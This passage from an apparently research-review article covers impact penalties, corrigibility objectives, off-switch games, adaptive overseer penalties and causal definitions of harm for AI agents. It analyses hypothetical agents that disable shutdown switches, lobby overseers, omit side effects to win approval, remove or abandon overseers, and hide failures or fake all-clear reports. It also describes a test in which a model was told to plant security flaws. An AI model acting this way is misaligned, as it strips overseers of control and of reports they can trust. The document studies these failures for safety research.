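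His worry went beyond extreme settings. Almost anything an AI does might make people slightly more likely to switch it off, and that would change how well it could achieve every goal. If the only act that people fully accept is the one that defines the unit of impact, every other act could incur too large a penalty. Turner saw an advantage in the same effect, because an agent penalised for changing its chance of being shut down has a reason to avoid acts people would disapprove of, at least if it expects them to find out.

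SafeLife gives some support to the optimists, since at a λ of 0.1 the agents performed about as well as PPO and did less damage. But those tasks don't require much power, whereas an agent curing a disease or running a company has to change a great deal. Nobody has shown that any value of λ would allow the useful plans for such jobs and block the catastrophic ones. In 2019, Barnett described the debate as informal and scattered across forum comments. Several participants doubted that the method would work but still thought it had taught them a lot about what impact is.

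Turner changed his mind about what the method was for. In the discussion under Barnett's article, he called it a mistake to have introduced it with all possible goals as auxiliary rewards. In a later review of his 2018 post, he wrote that seeking power was the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, because an agent mostly has reason to hurt people when doing so makes it better able to reach its goal. He therefore suggested penalising an agent for becoming more able to do its task. An agent that makes paperclips would lose points for any step that greatly increased how many paperclips it could make. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also emphasises power-seeking.

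This version needs no auxiliary rewards. It also makes the subagent trick harder, because a helper that is good at making paperclips increases the agent's ability to make them, which is the only ability the penalty measures. The trick is still possible if the agent can restrict its own future actions in advance, because what it can achieve depends on which actions it has left open to itself. This version also loses most of the protection against ordinary side effects, since breaking a vase or killing a bystander unconnected to the factory doesn't change how well a robot can make paperclips.

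## Ranking safety terms above the task

Attainable utility preservation subtracts its penalty from the task reward, so a robot will still disable its supervisor if the reward is large enough. Nayebi instead puts the same kind of penalty into a ranked list of objectives, with the task at the bottom, to make the agent corrigible, meaning that it does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, still weighs the penalty against the task reward but increases the penalty's weight each time the agent does harm.

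### Waiting for permission

Nayebi starts from the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or veto its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how much the robot gains by waiting rather than taking the better of the other two options. If the human always judges correctly, the gain is either the expected harm that a veto prevents or the expected benefit that the robot would give up by switching itself off, whichever is smaller.

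Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 8 on average, and waiting for the human's answer is worth 9. If the human gives the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting is worth 8.1 − 0.1 = 8, the same as acting. If the human errs more often, the robot has a reason to disable the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot that is very unsure what people want keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

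*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

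| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that has exactly the person's goals skips the question half the time. But if it can tell the person which code it has, the person can decide correctly every time, and always asking gives an average payoff of 2.

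### Why one reward is not enough

Designers could reward obedience directly, but the amount has to be exactly right. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars earn 1 point both before and after the press. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby people about when to press the button, and it lobbies them to delay. If electric cars instead earn 2 points after the press, the lobbying stops, but if they earn 2.5, the agent lobbies people to press the button sooner. Holtman's solution is to have the agent calculate the balancing amount when the button is pressed.

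In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for corrigibility. The agent should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that obey in the same way, and otherwise do its job. Nayebi proves that no single reward meets all five in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, rewrite its own reward, and reach catastrophes that score well under the reward.

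### Five terms and their weights

Nayebi's agent plays a version of Garber's game in which it can also send the human a message. Its objective has five terms:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for an answer, and −1 if it acts without one or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and falls to −1 if it disables a working switch.
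3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores, so it lies between 0 and −1. The agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it compares the scores it expects.
5. The task score lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises the sum of these terms, multiplied by weights α₁ to α₅. The weights have to decrease down the list and satisfy three conditions:

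α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min|

Here c_min is the value of the fourth term for the mildest impact the agent can have. If B is 1 and c_min is −0.5, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. The second weight needs no condition of its own, because an agent that waits has not disabled the switch.

Suppose the agent has a plan that the human would refuse if they knew everything about it. The table shows the weighted scores for several ways the agent could proceed.

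| What the agent does | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains everything and is refused | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Lies and gets approval | 10 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Disables the switch and acts | −10 | −8 | 6 | −2.5 | 1 | −13.5 |
| Leaves out a side effect of 0.5 and gets approval | 10 | 0 | 6 | −2.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Leaves out a side effect of 0.1 and gets approval | 10 | 0 | 6 | −0.5 | 1 | 16.5 |

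The last plan wins because its side effect is smaller in magnitude than c_min. Any fourth weight above 10 would rule it out in this example. The general condition requires a weight above 20 when c_min is −0.1, because task scores can be as low as −1. Either way, the weights above it would have to rise too. The agent still adds every term into one number, although Nayebi calls the objective lexicographic. The safety terms are guaranteed to outweigh the task only if the task score is capped and no impact is smaller in magnitude than c_min.

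### What the theorems guarantee

For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact on the auxiliary scores. Within those limits, the policy does the task as well as it can. The waiting is unsurprising, since the deference term rewards it directly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this approach doesn't need an agent that is uncertain about what people want. The result holds no matter how badly the human judges.

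An obedient agent can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the human approves everything, including a plan worth −2 when stopping would be worth −1. To show that the agent does no net harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human refuses every plan that looks worse than stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average.

Real systems would have to learn the terms from data. If the learned objective is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, the chance of a violation is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). For the weights above, C is 3.2, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16 per cent. The bound is hard to apply because it depends on the model's worst error in any possible situation, while a test can estimate its average error. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each term in language models, such as checking statements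 against retrieved facts, but doesn't test the full objective in an experiment.

Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create copies of themselves, provided the copies inherit the same values. It requires the safety margins to be larger than anything the agent could gain later by breaking a rule now. For the example weights, the smallest margin is 0.5. As an upper limit on the size of a round's score, positive or negative, the theorem uses the sum of the weights, which is 30, so the condition is

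0.5 > 2 × 30 × γ / (1 − γ).

This holds only if γ is below about 0.008, meaning the agent ignores almost everything after the present step. Nayebi gives a limit of 0.2 when c_min is −0.5, reasoning that the designer can keep raising the fourth weight. But the three weights above it must stay larger, so they have to rise too, and the limit is then below 0.06 for any choice of weights. For higher values of γ, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward alone would barely help here, because it supplies only 1 of the 30 points.

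The bound also loosens quickly with time. Even if clipping allowed a γ of 0.9, running for 100 rounds would multiply the effect of any error by about 339,000. Nayebi also measures lost human control on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent breaks no rules for 100 rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this measure ever passing 0.5 is at most 99.9 per cent.

None of this applies once somebody has altered the agent's values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing until the program finishes and then misbehaves. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. People can still prove things about particular agents or test them for a limited number of steps. The test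 in Nayebi's proof is lenient, since it passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations is below a quarter.

### Whether the switch term protects the person

The second term counts the switch as working if a human reply of "off" would lead to shutdown, even if no human is left to reply. A robot that locks its overseer in a cupboard but leaves the receiver working therefore loses nothing on this term.

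The deference term helps at first, because a robot that attacks the overseer without asking scores −10 instead of 10. But once the overseer is gone, the robot earns 10 points for waiting in every later round, whether or not anyone answers. The game cannot represent silence, since the human always replies "on" or "off". If the robot's software treated silence as permission, the robot could carry on as the drone did. The truthfulness term stops the robot from getting approval with a false statement, but as Nayebi acknowledges, a true message can leave out something important.

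The remaining term, low impact, depends on the auxiliary scores, which the 2025 version lets the designer choose. In a revision published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a score for the probability that someone or something other than the agent could switch it off within one step. If only the overseer can reach the switch, removing them lowers this score from 1 to 0. With two auxiliary scores, the average change is 0.5, which lowers the robot's total by 2.5 points under the example weights, more than the 2-point gap between the best and worst task scores. With ten auxiliary scores, the penalty for the same act is only 0.5 points, so the designer would have to raise the weights.

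The added score protects the overseer only while no one else can press the switch. If two people can reach it, the robot can remove one of them without lowering the score. The score also does not protect bystanders, or an overseer who already could not reach the switch. A designer could add another score for whether each person is alive, but would then have to decide which people to include.

The revision also gives the robot a reason not to rescue its overseer. It compares each action with doing nothing for one step, and counts increases as well as decreases. Suppose the only person who can reach the switch is choking. If the robot does nothing, the person will soon die and no one will be able to reach the switch, so a rescue counts as an impact of 0.5. An optimal robot would let the person die. The 2025 version used the present state as its baseline, which would favour the rescue but would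 also give the robot a reason to stop the overseer from leaving for lunch.

The fourth term applies even when humans approve, so the optimal robot never proposes a job that changes any auxiliary score, even if everyone would welcome the result. The robot also has to ask before every action, and the model includes no penalty for asking.

### A price that rises after each failure

Overman and Bayati do not try to fix the right weights in advance. At each step, the main agent considers several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them, a₀, is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A panel of overseers, which may be weaker models, then scores every action. The penalty for action a in state s is

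Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ × Δ. This is the penalty from attainable utility preservation with the overseers' scores in place of Q-values. It keeps the absolute value, so an action that every overseer rates as safer than the fallback also incurs a penalty.

After each step, the system adjusts the penalty weight:

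λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm done at that step (from 0 to 1), α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.03. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten is a failure.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm is at most the target α plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the fallback is always available and harmless, that every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's score, and that the system learns how much harm each action did. Short delays and random errors in this feedback have little effect on the bound, but a constant bias can leave the true average harm above the target.

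The last assumption raises the problem of evaluators again, because if an agent hides its failures or removes the people who report them, λ falls and the agent gets more freedom. The guarantee also limits only the average failure rate, so a target of 5 per cent allows about 50 failures in 1,000 steps, and λ rises only after a failure happens. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which would include the death of an overseer.

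### Results on code, games and a grid

The main experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution, shown alongside four random files from the project. The quickest solution never contained a planted flaw and served as the fallback.

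For comparison, the last column below gives the share of problems solved by choosing at random between the quickest and the most thorough solution, in proportions that produce the same rate of flaws. It is calculated from the first and last rows.

| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
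| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets or below them, but it gave up most of the benefit of the thorough solutions and did only slightly better than random choice. The overseers evidently could not tell flawed code from sound code very well. Calibration can hold down the failure rate with poor overseers, but only by rejecting a lot of good work. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers planted flaws 30 per cent of the time, and with a target of 5 per cent the system fell back on the safe option in 66 per cent of cases. The researchers also knew which solutions contained flaws because they had requested them. In ordinary use, somebody would have to find the flaws before λ could be adjusted.

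Recalibration was more useful when conditions changed. In one test, the share of problems with a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted flawed solutions 6.1 per cent of the time while the share was high. A majority vote of the same overseers, with a threshold that also adapted, accepted them 18.2 per cent of the time.

The loss of reward differed between two text adventure games that track ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15 per cent cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing the agent's reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10 per cent cut them from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but the agent kept only 76 per cent of its reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and, in separate calls, judged the violations, so the judge may miss the same violations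 as the player. Violations counted only if a less harmful option was available.

Overman and Bayati also compared their recalibration method with a fixed penalty weight in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. About 23 per cent of each agent's steps were harmful, but the recalibrated agent earned 70 points and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. In a pair of 70-step runs, recalibration reduced the number of animals harmed in summer from 88 to 61. In winter it increased the number from 19 to 55, because the agent became less cautious when there were fewer animals to harm.

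## Forbidding harm by a causal definition

Impact penalties measure how much changes, whether or not anyone ends up worse off, which is why a robot with Nayebi's revised objective may let its overseer choke. Some researchers have instead tried to define harm to a person, so that a machine can specifically avoid it. Most start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms somebody if they would have been better off without it. The difficulty is in determining what would have happened without the act.

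### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each action with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, the outcome is y, and U is the person's utility. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced, with each outcome weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The formula ignores cases in which the default would have been worse, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss.

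Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The table shows the outcomes for 100 patients if a fatal reaction to treatment 2 is equally likely whether or not the patient would have recovered untreated.

| | Survivors | Saved by the treatment | Killed, but would have lived untreated |
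|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Maximising survival gives no reason to choose one treatment over the other. The formula gives an expected harm of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. This fits Richens and colleagues' observation that doctors favour treatment 1.

Their agent maximises U − λh, so it can still cause harm if the benefit is large enough. If treatment 2 were the only drug, giving it would score 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding it would score 0.5, so the agent would give the drug whenever λ was below 3.

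The researchers also used the formula to choose a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a model that others had fitted to clinical trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2 per cent of the benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 per cent cut it by 90 per cent.

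However, even the higher dose harms few patients under the model's parameters. About 0.4 per cent of patients on 19.3 mg do worse than they would without the drug, compared with about 0.1 per cent on 17.3 mg. The model also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason for choosing a lower dose.

### What outcomes alone can't show

Richens and colleagues claim that no objective based only on actions and their outcomes can reliably avoid harm. Suppose treatments A and B each save 80 of every 100 patients, 50 of whom would survive untreated. In one hospital, A kills only patients who would have died anyway, so its harm is 0. In another, A kills only patients who would otherwise have recovered, so its harm is 0.2. The harm from B is 0.1 in both.

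Both hospitals would report the same survival rates for every treatment, so an objective that depends only on the treatment and the outcome ranks A and B the same way in both. In one of them, it therefore allows the more harmful treatment for no gain in survival. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that for any such objective, including one learned from human feedback, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes an optimal policy needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem requires that the person's preferences depend on the outcome, and not just on the action, for the default action and at least two others.

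The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. The paper's own agent also needs to know which hospital it is in, and it can't work that out from survival rates. Based on those rates alone, the harm of treatment 2 could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The proof assumes the agent has a correct causal model. In practice, that model would have to come from knowledge of how the drug works, for example from a test for the fatal reaction.

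Another example from the paper shows how avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. An assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade. It changes the size of the stake or cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade only if λ is above about 12. With a lower λ, it multiplies the stake by 20, which can turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000.

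### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, roughly the welfare a person can reasonably expect. An action with outcome o harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative caused o rather than a better outcome, o′.

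The same researchers give a formula for the amount of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, set it at

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

using whichever alternative gives the largest figure. Suppose a waiter expects a $20 tip and the customer has only $5. Leaving $5 does no harm, since nothing better was possible, and leaving $1 does $4 worth of harm.

For the two treatments, they take recovery as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 fails to save 20 per cent, and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of those, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of all patients. Treatment 2 is still the more harmful, but by a much smaller margin than before.

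Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a designer can choose another default, such as the clinical guidelines, and that people normally compare a medicine with a placebo. In their view, a drug that works less well than another is less beneficial, not harmful. Under either approach, somebody has to decide what patients are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues regard this requirement as an advantage because it shows where people disagree, such as over whether a doctor who ends a dying patient's pain does harm.

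Beckers and colleagues' definition is also harder to compute, because applying it requires searching through alternative actions and combinations of other facts. Richens and colleagues point out that it can't handle their aripiprazole model, in which the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to need only a few variables.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

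Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the bombing shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by changing the action while holding some other facts as they were. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them, so the drone harmed them.

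Richens and colleagues show that the same method can lead us to blame the wrong person. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. If his officer swims out, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, the second will. The officer stays and the soldier dies. The definition holds fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. On that assumption a rescue would have worked, so the officer's decision counts as harm, although nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier.

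Richens and colleagues instead let the designer leave out particular chains of cause and effect. To judge the drone, the designer ignores its effect on the rebels. But the designer has to know which effects to ignore, and Richens and colleagues choose differently in two cases with the same causal diagram. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob before a second thief can take $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. The researchers think the thief harmed Bob but the shooter did not harm the captive, so they ignore the first thief's effect on the second but count the shooter's effect on the torturer. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets designers get the verdict they want.

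The causal definition's verdicts can depend on which actions a designer lists. For example, a self-driving car might swerve into a fence and injure its driver to avoid a crash that would have injured him more. This counts as harm but not "strict harm", which requires that the person would have done at least as well under the alternative. If the driver could have steered clear after a warning, and the model lists a warning as an option, swerving becomes strict harm. A manufacturer could avoid that verdict by leaving the warning out of the model.

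### Failing to help

If the default action is to stand still, failing to help never counts as harm, just as an inaction baseline does not penalize it. A designer can make rescue the default for a robot lifeguard, but must then decide in advance whom the robot has a duty to help.

A default utility can express some duties. A golfer who keeps a spare set of clubs does not harm a friend who had no reason to expect them, but may harm a caddie who has received a set every year. A default works less well when two people could have prevented the same loss. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as harm only if Bob's default is that nobody robs him. But Alice's decision also leaves him below that default, so it counts as harm too, although she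 owed him nothing.

### Harm and risk across many people

Maximizing total utility can mean killing a healthy hospital visitor so that his organs save five patients. Beckers and colleagues say their approach avoids this if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health. Taking the organs then harms the visitor, while refusing harms no one. But refusing is harmless only if the patients' current state includes dying of their illness. If their default is to stay alive, refusing harms five people and taking the organs harms one.

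They also suggest penalizing policies that harm an identifiable group much more than the average person, and the visitor could count as a group of one. If every policy harms some group this way, the penalty no longer distinguishes between policies, and the choice again depends on the sum of individual harms.

Small risks to many people raise a different problem. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compared one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for five million people, or five deaths on average. He argued that most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. They also think it worse to expose a city to poisonous gas at that level of risk than to let one person die. Yet they would rather have five million people run the same risk by driving to buy headache pills than leave them with their headaches, so their judgements seem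 circular.

Beckers and colleagues explain the circle by replacing each probability with a weight, since people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. Such weights may describe human judgement well, but they would be dangerous in a machine's objective. If the machine rounds one in a million down to zero, it can impose that risk on eight billion people and count no harm, although about 8,000 of them would die. Beckers and colleagues say policy-makers would have to decide how far to follow people's actual judgements.

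### A gate that looks ahead

Balogh avoids the question of what would have happened otherwise by listing the harms in advance, including failing to help. In the simulated water world, the learner has two steps to serve a request. An action gets a grade of 0 if it gives someone poisoned water, 0.2 if it causes a missed request, and 1 otherwise.

A filter on immediate harm would miss some cases. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the learner spends one step on its own work, nobody suffers yet, but its only choices on the next step are to miss the request or to serve poison. Balogh's gate therefore grades an action by what it leaves possible:

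g(s, a) = min(ℓ(s, a), min over s′ of max over b of g(s′, b)).

Here ℓ is the immediate grade, s′ is any state that could follow, and b is any action available there. The formula takes the worst next state and the best response to it. If the learner does its own work, that action scores min(1, 0.2) = 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1, because the learner still has one step in which to serve the request safely. The gate permits only actions that score at least one half, so the learner replaces the water.

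Balogh proves that a learner that always takes an action with the best available g never causes worse harm than the least it could guarantee from the start. This holds however events unfold and whatever the reward for the learner's own work. A learned estimate of g is good enough if its error is always below 0.1.

Balogh compared versions of the gate from 162 starting situations in the water world and a similar world where the learner can say a harmful word. With no gate, 144 episodes ended in avoidable harm. A gate that considered only immediate harm let through 18 avoidable missed requests. The learned gate let through none with any of three trained networks, but the learner's average reward for its own work fell from 68.67 with no gate to 22.73.

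The guarantee can carry over from one world to others with any number of people from two upwards. Balogh sorts every combination of situation and action into 27 roles, such as "own work, poisoned water, two steps left". A check of the 27 learned values in one world is enough for the whole family if three conditions hold:

- Actions with the same role have the same immediate grade in every world.
- They lead to next states that offer the same sets of roles.
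- The same sets of roles occur in every world, and wherever harm is unavoidable, the learner can choose between a missed request and poisoning.

These conditions fail if two people can ask for water at once. With clean water and two steps left, a learner that does its own work first can serve only one of them, but the old values still permit it to work. They also fail if the water can run out, because the learner may give the last dose to someone who didn't ask. The guarantee also assumes a correct model of each action's consequences and a gate that nothing can alter. The gate doesn't stop the learner from disabling its supervisor.

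### People missing from the record

Definitions of harm don't prevent a system from improving its score by deleting people from the data. If a school removes a pupil from its results and the pupil's life doesn't change, there is no harm under either comparative definition, so preventing the deletion still requires something like a fixed roster. If the pupil later loses support because of the deletion, that is harm, but the system will count it only if its causal model still includes the pupil.

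Balogh tested a related case by giving learners a new action, "hide". In one version, hiding always produced a report that all was well. A learner whose gate had learned from such reports hid on nearly every step, and about half the time someone was waiting for water. Real harm was 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, while reported harm was zero. In another version, hiding made the waiting person vanish from the learner's view.

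A learner whose gate tracked people's actual state did no avoidable harm in either version. Its list of harms counted a request that disappeared unmet as missed. The learner could still hide people who needed nothing. Balogh notes that this defence fails if a learner can fake the relief itself, so that a thirsty person appears to have had water.

### When every option harms someone

When harm is measured against a default action, a ban on harm always permits at least the default, because the default can't be worse than itself. But the default can still be unsafe. If treatment 2 is the only drug and the default is no treatment, the ban forbids the drug, and 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20.

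With recovery as the default utility, both options count as harmful, so the ban would forbid both. Choosing the less harmful option works better here and favors the drug, which harms 20 patients in 100. Withholding it harms 40, since it would have cured four-fifths of the 50 who die without it. But this rule can't decide between equal harms, as when a parent must choose which of two children will live. Beckers and colleagues count either choice as strict harm.

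If no action scores one half, Balogh's gate permits those with the highest score, so a learner with poisoned water and one step left misses the request instead of serving poison. When an action affects several people, the gate uses the lowest of their scores, so it ranks ten missed requests above one poisoning. If every option poisons somebody, poisoning one person and poisoning ten both score 0, and the learner chooses between them based on its own reward.

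The gate also checks every possible next state, however unlikely. Outside a simulation, almost any action has a tiny chance of leading to a death. If the model includes those chances, every action scores 0 and the fallback permits them all, including deliberate killing. To avoid this, a designer would have to set a probability below which the gate ignores a risk, and many people could then face risks just below that threshold.

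## Penalties based on what other people can do

A penalty on changes in a robot's own abilities can miss what people lose, as with the family locked out of the kitchen. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) therefore rewards an agent for how well others can do after it has finished. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to programs that plan from a written model of the world.

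### The next person in the kitchen

Suppose a robot uses a shared kitchen before some students do. The robot learns, while the students follow fixed habits. At each step it earns α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is its own task reward. On the step that ends its task it also earns

γ × α₂ × F(s′),

where s′ is the state in which it leaves the kitchen and F(s′) measures how well later users can do from there. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's own reward and other people's prospects count.

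The robot may not know who comes next, so it works from a list of value functions. Each V gives one possible user's expected future reward, and P(V) is its probability. The paper offers three versions of F:

- Σ P(V) × V(s′), the average over possible users.
- The lowest V(s′) of any user with a probability above zero.
- Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot loses points for leaving someone worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

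In one experiment, six agents want to play with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. With the average, it leaves the doll near most of the others. With the lowest value, it shortens the trip for whoever is farthest away. With the third version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would leave one agent worse off.

A designer who can tell people apart can give each person i a separate coefficient, or reward the agent only for the prospects of the worst-off:

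min over i of αᵢ × Σ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′),

where the sum covers the value functions that person i might have. The coefficient can backfire here. Suppose Ann expects 5 points and Ben 8. Doubling Ann's coefficient turns her 5 into 10, so the minimum becomes Ben's 8 and the robot stops attending to Ann. If the scores are negative, doubling her coefficient has the intended effect.

The kitchen experiments compare a robot that considers only itself, one that imagines it will be the next user, and one that considers the person who actually comes next. Each cell gives the extra steps for the robot, then for the next user.

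| Robot considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Itself as the next user | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The actual next user | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, a considerate robot closes the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In the peanut test, the next user has an allergy, so the robot has to disinfect the kitchen, not just wipe it. In the salt test, a tall robot that imagines itself as the next user puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to get it. The method in the second row adapts Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks method but leaves out its baseline. The robot in the third row also knew exactly what the next user wanted, which a real kitchen robot would have to find out.

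Making an agent care more about others can lead to worse results. In a grid where agents share a key to a factory, a modest α₂ makes the first agent return the key, but a large α₂ makes it carry materials for the second agent, and the first agent loses more by doing this than the second agent saves. In another test, an agent that cares ten times as much about a gardener as about anyone else spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer route.

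Whether this design protects people from removal depends on how it scores someone who is missing. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested two agents that share the factory key at the same time. Each agent loses a point per step. If the first agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it returns the key, they score −25 and −33. Suppose the first agent could remove the second at the start without losing any points. If a missing agent scores 0, the results are −24 and 0, so removal beats returning the key whatever the caring coefficient. If the designers instead give a missing agent the same score as one that never gets the key, removal is no better than keeping the key.

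Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that it is hard to choose coefficients that correct for this.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A robot can measure people's control over events instead of estimating their rewards. Empowerment measures this control as the number of bits of information that a person's next few actions provide about the state that follows. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same state.

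In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that serve one user while a bystander is present. They generated 400 small grids in which the assistant moves boxes that may block either person. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The bystander was disempowered in 27 to 96 per cent of grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

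The highest and lowest rates came from the 100 grids in which the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped with it disempowered the bystander in 96 of these grids, while one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The second already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to interfere.

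In another grid, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves them there because the user's goal never appears in that spot. This counts as disempowerment, presumably because a random assistant would sometimes move the box.

Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less, and the method does not specify how much weight to give each person.

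### One person's power

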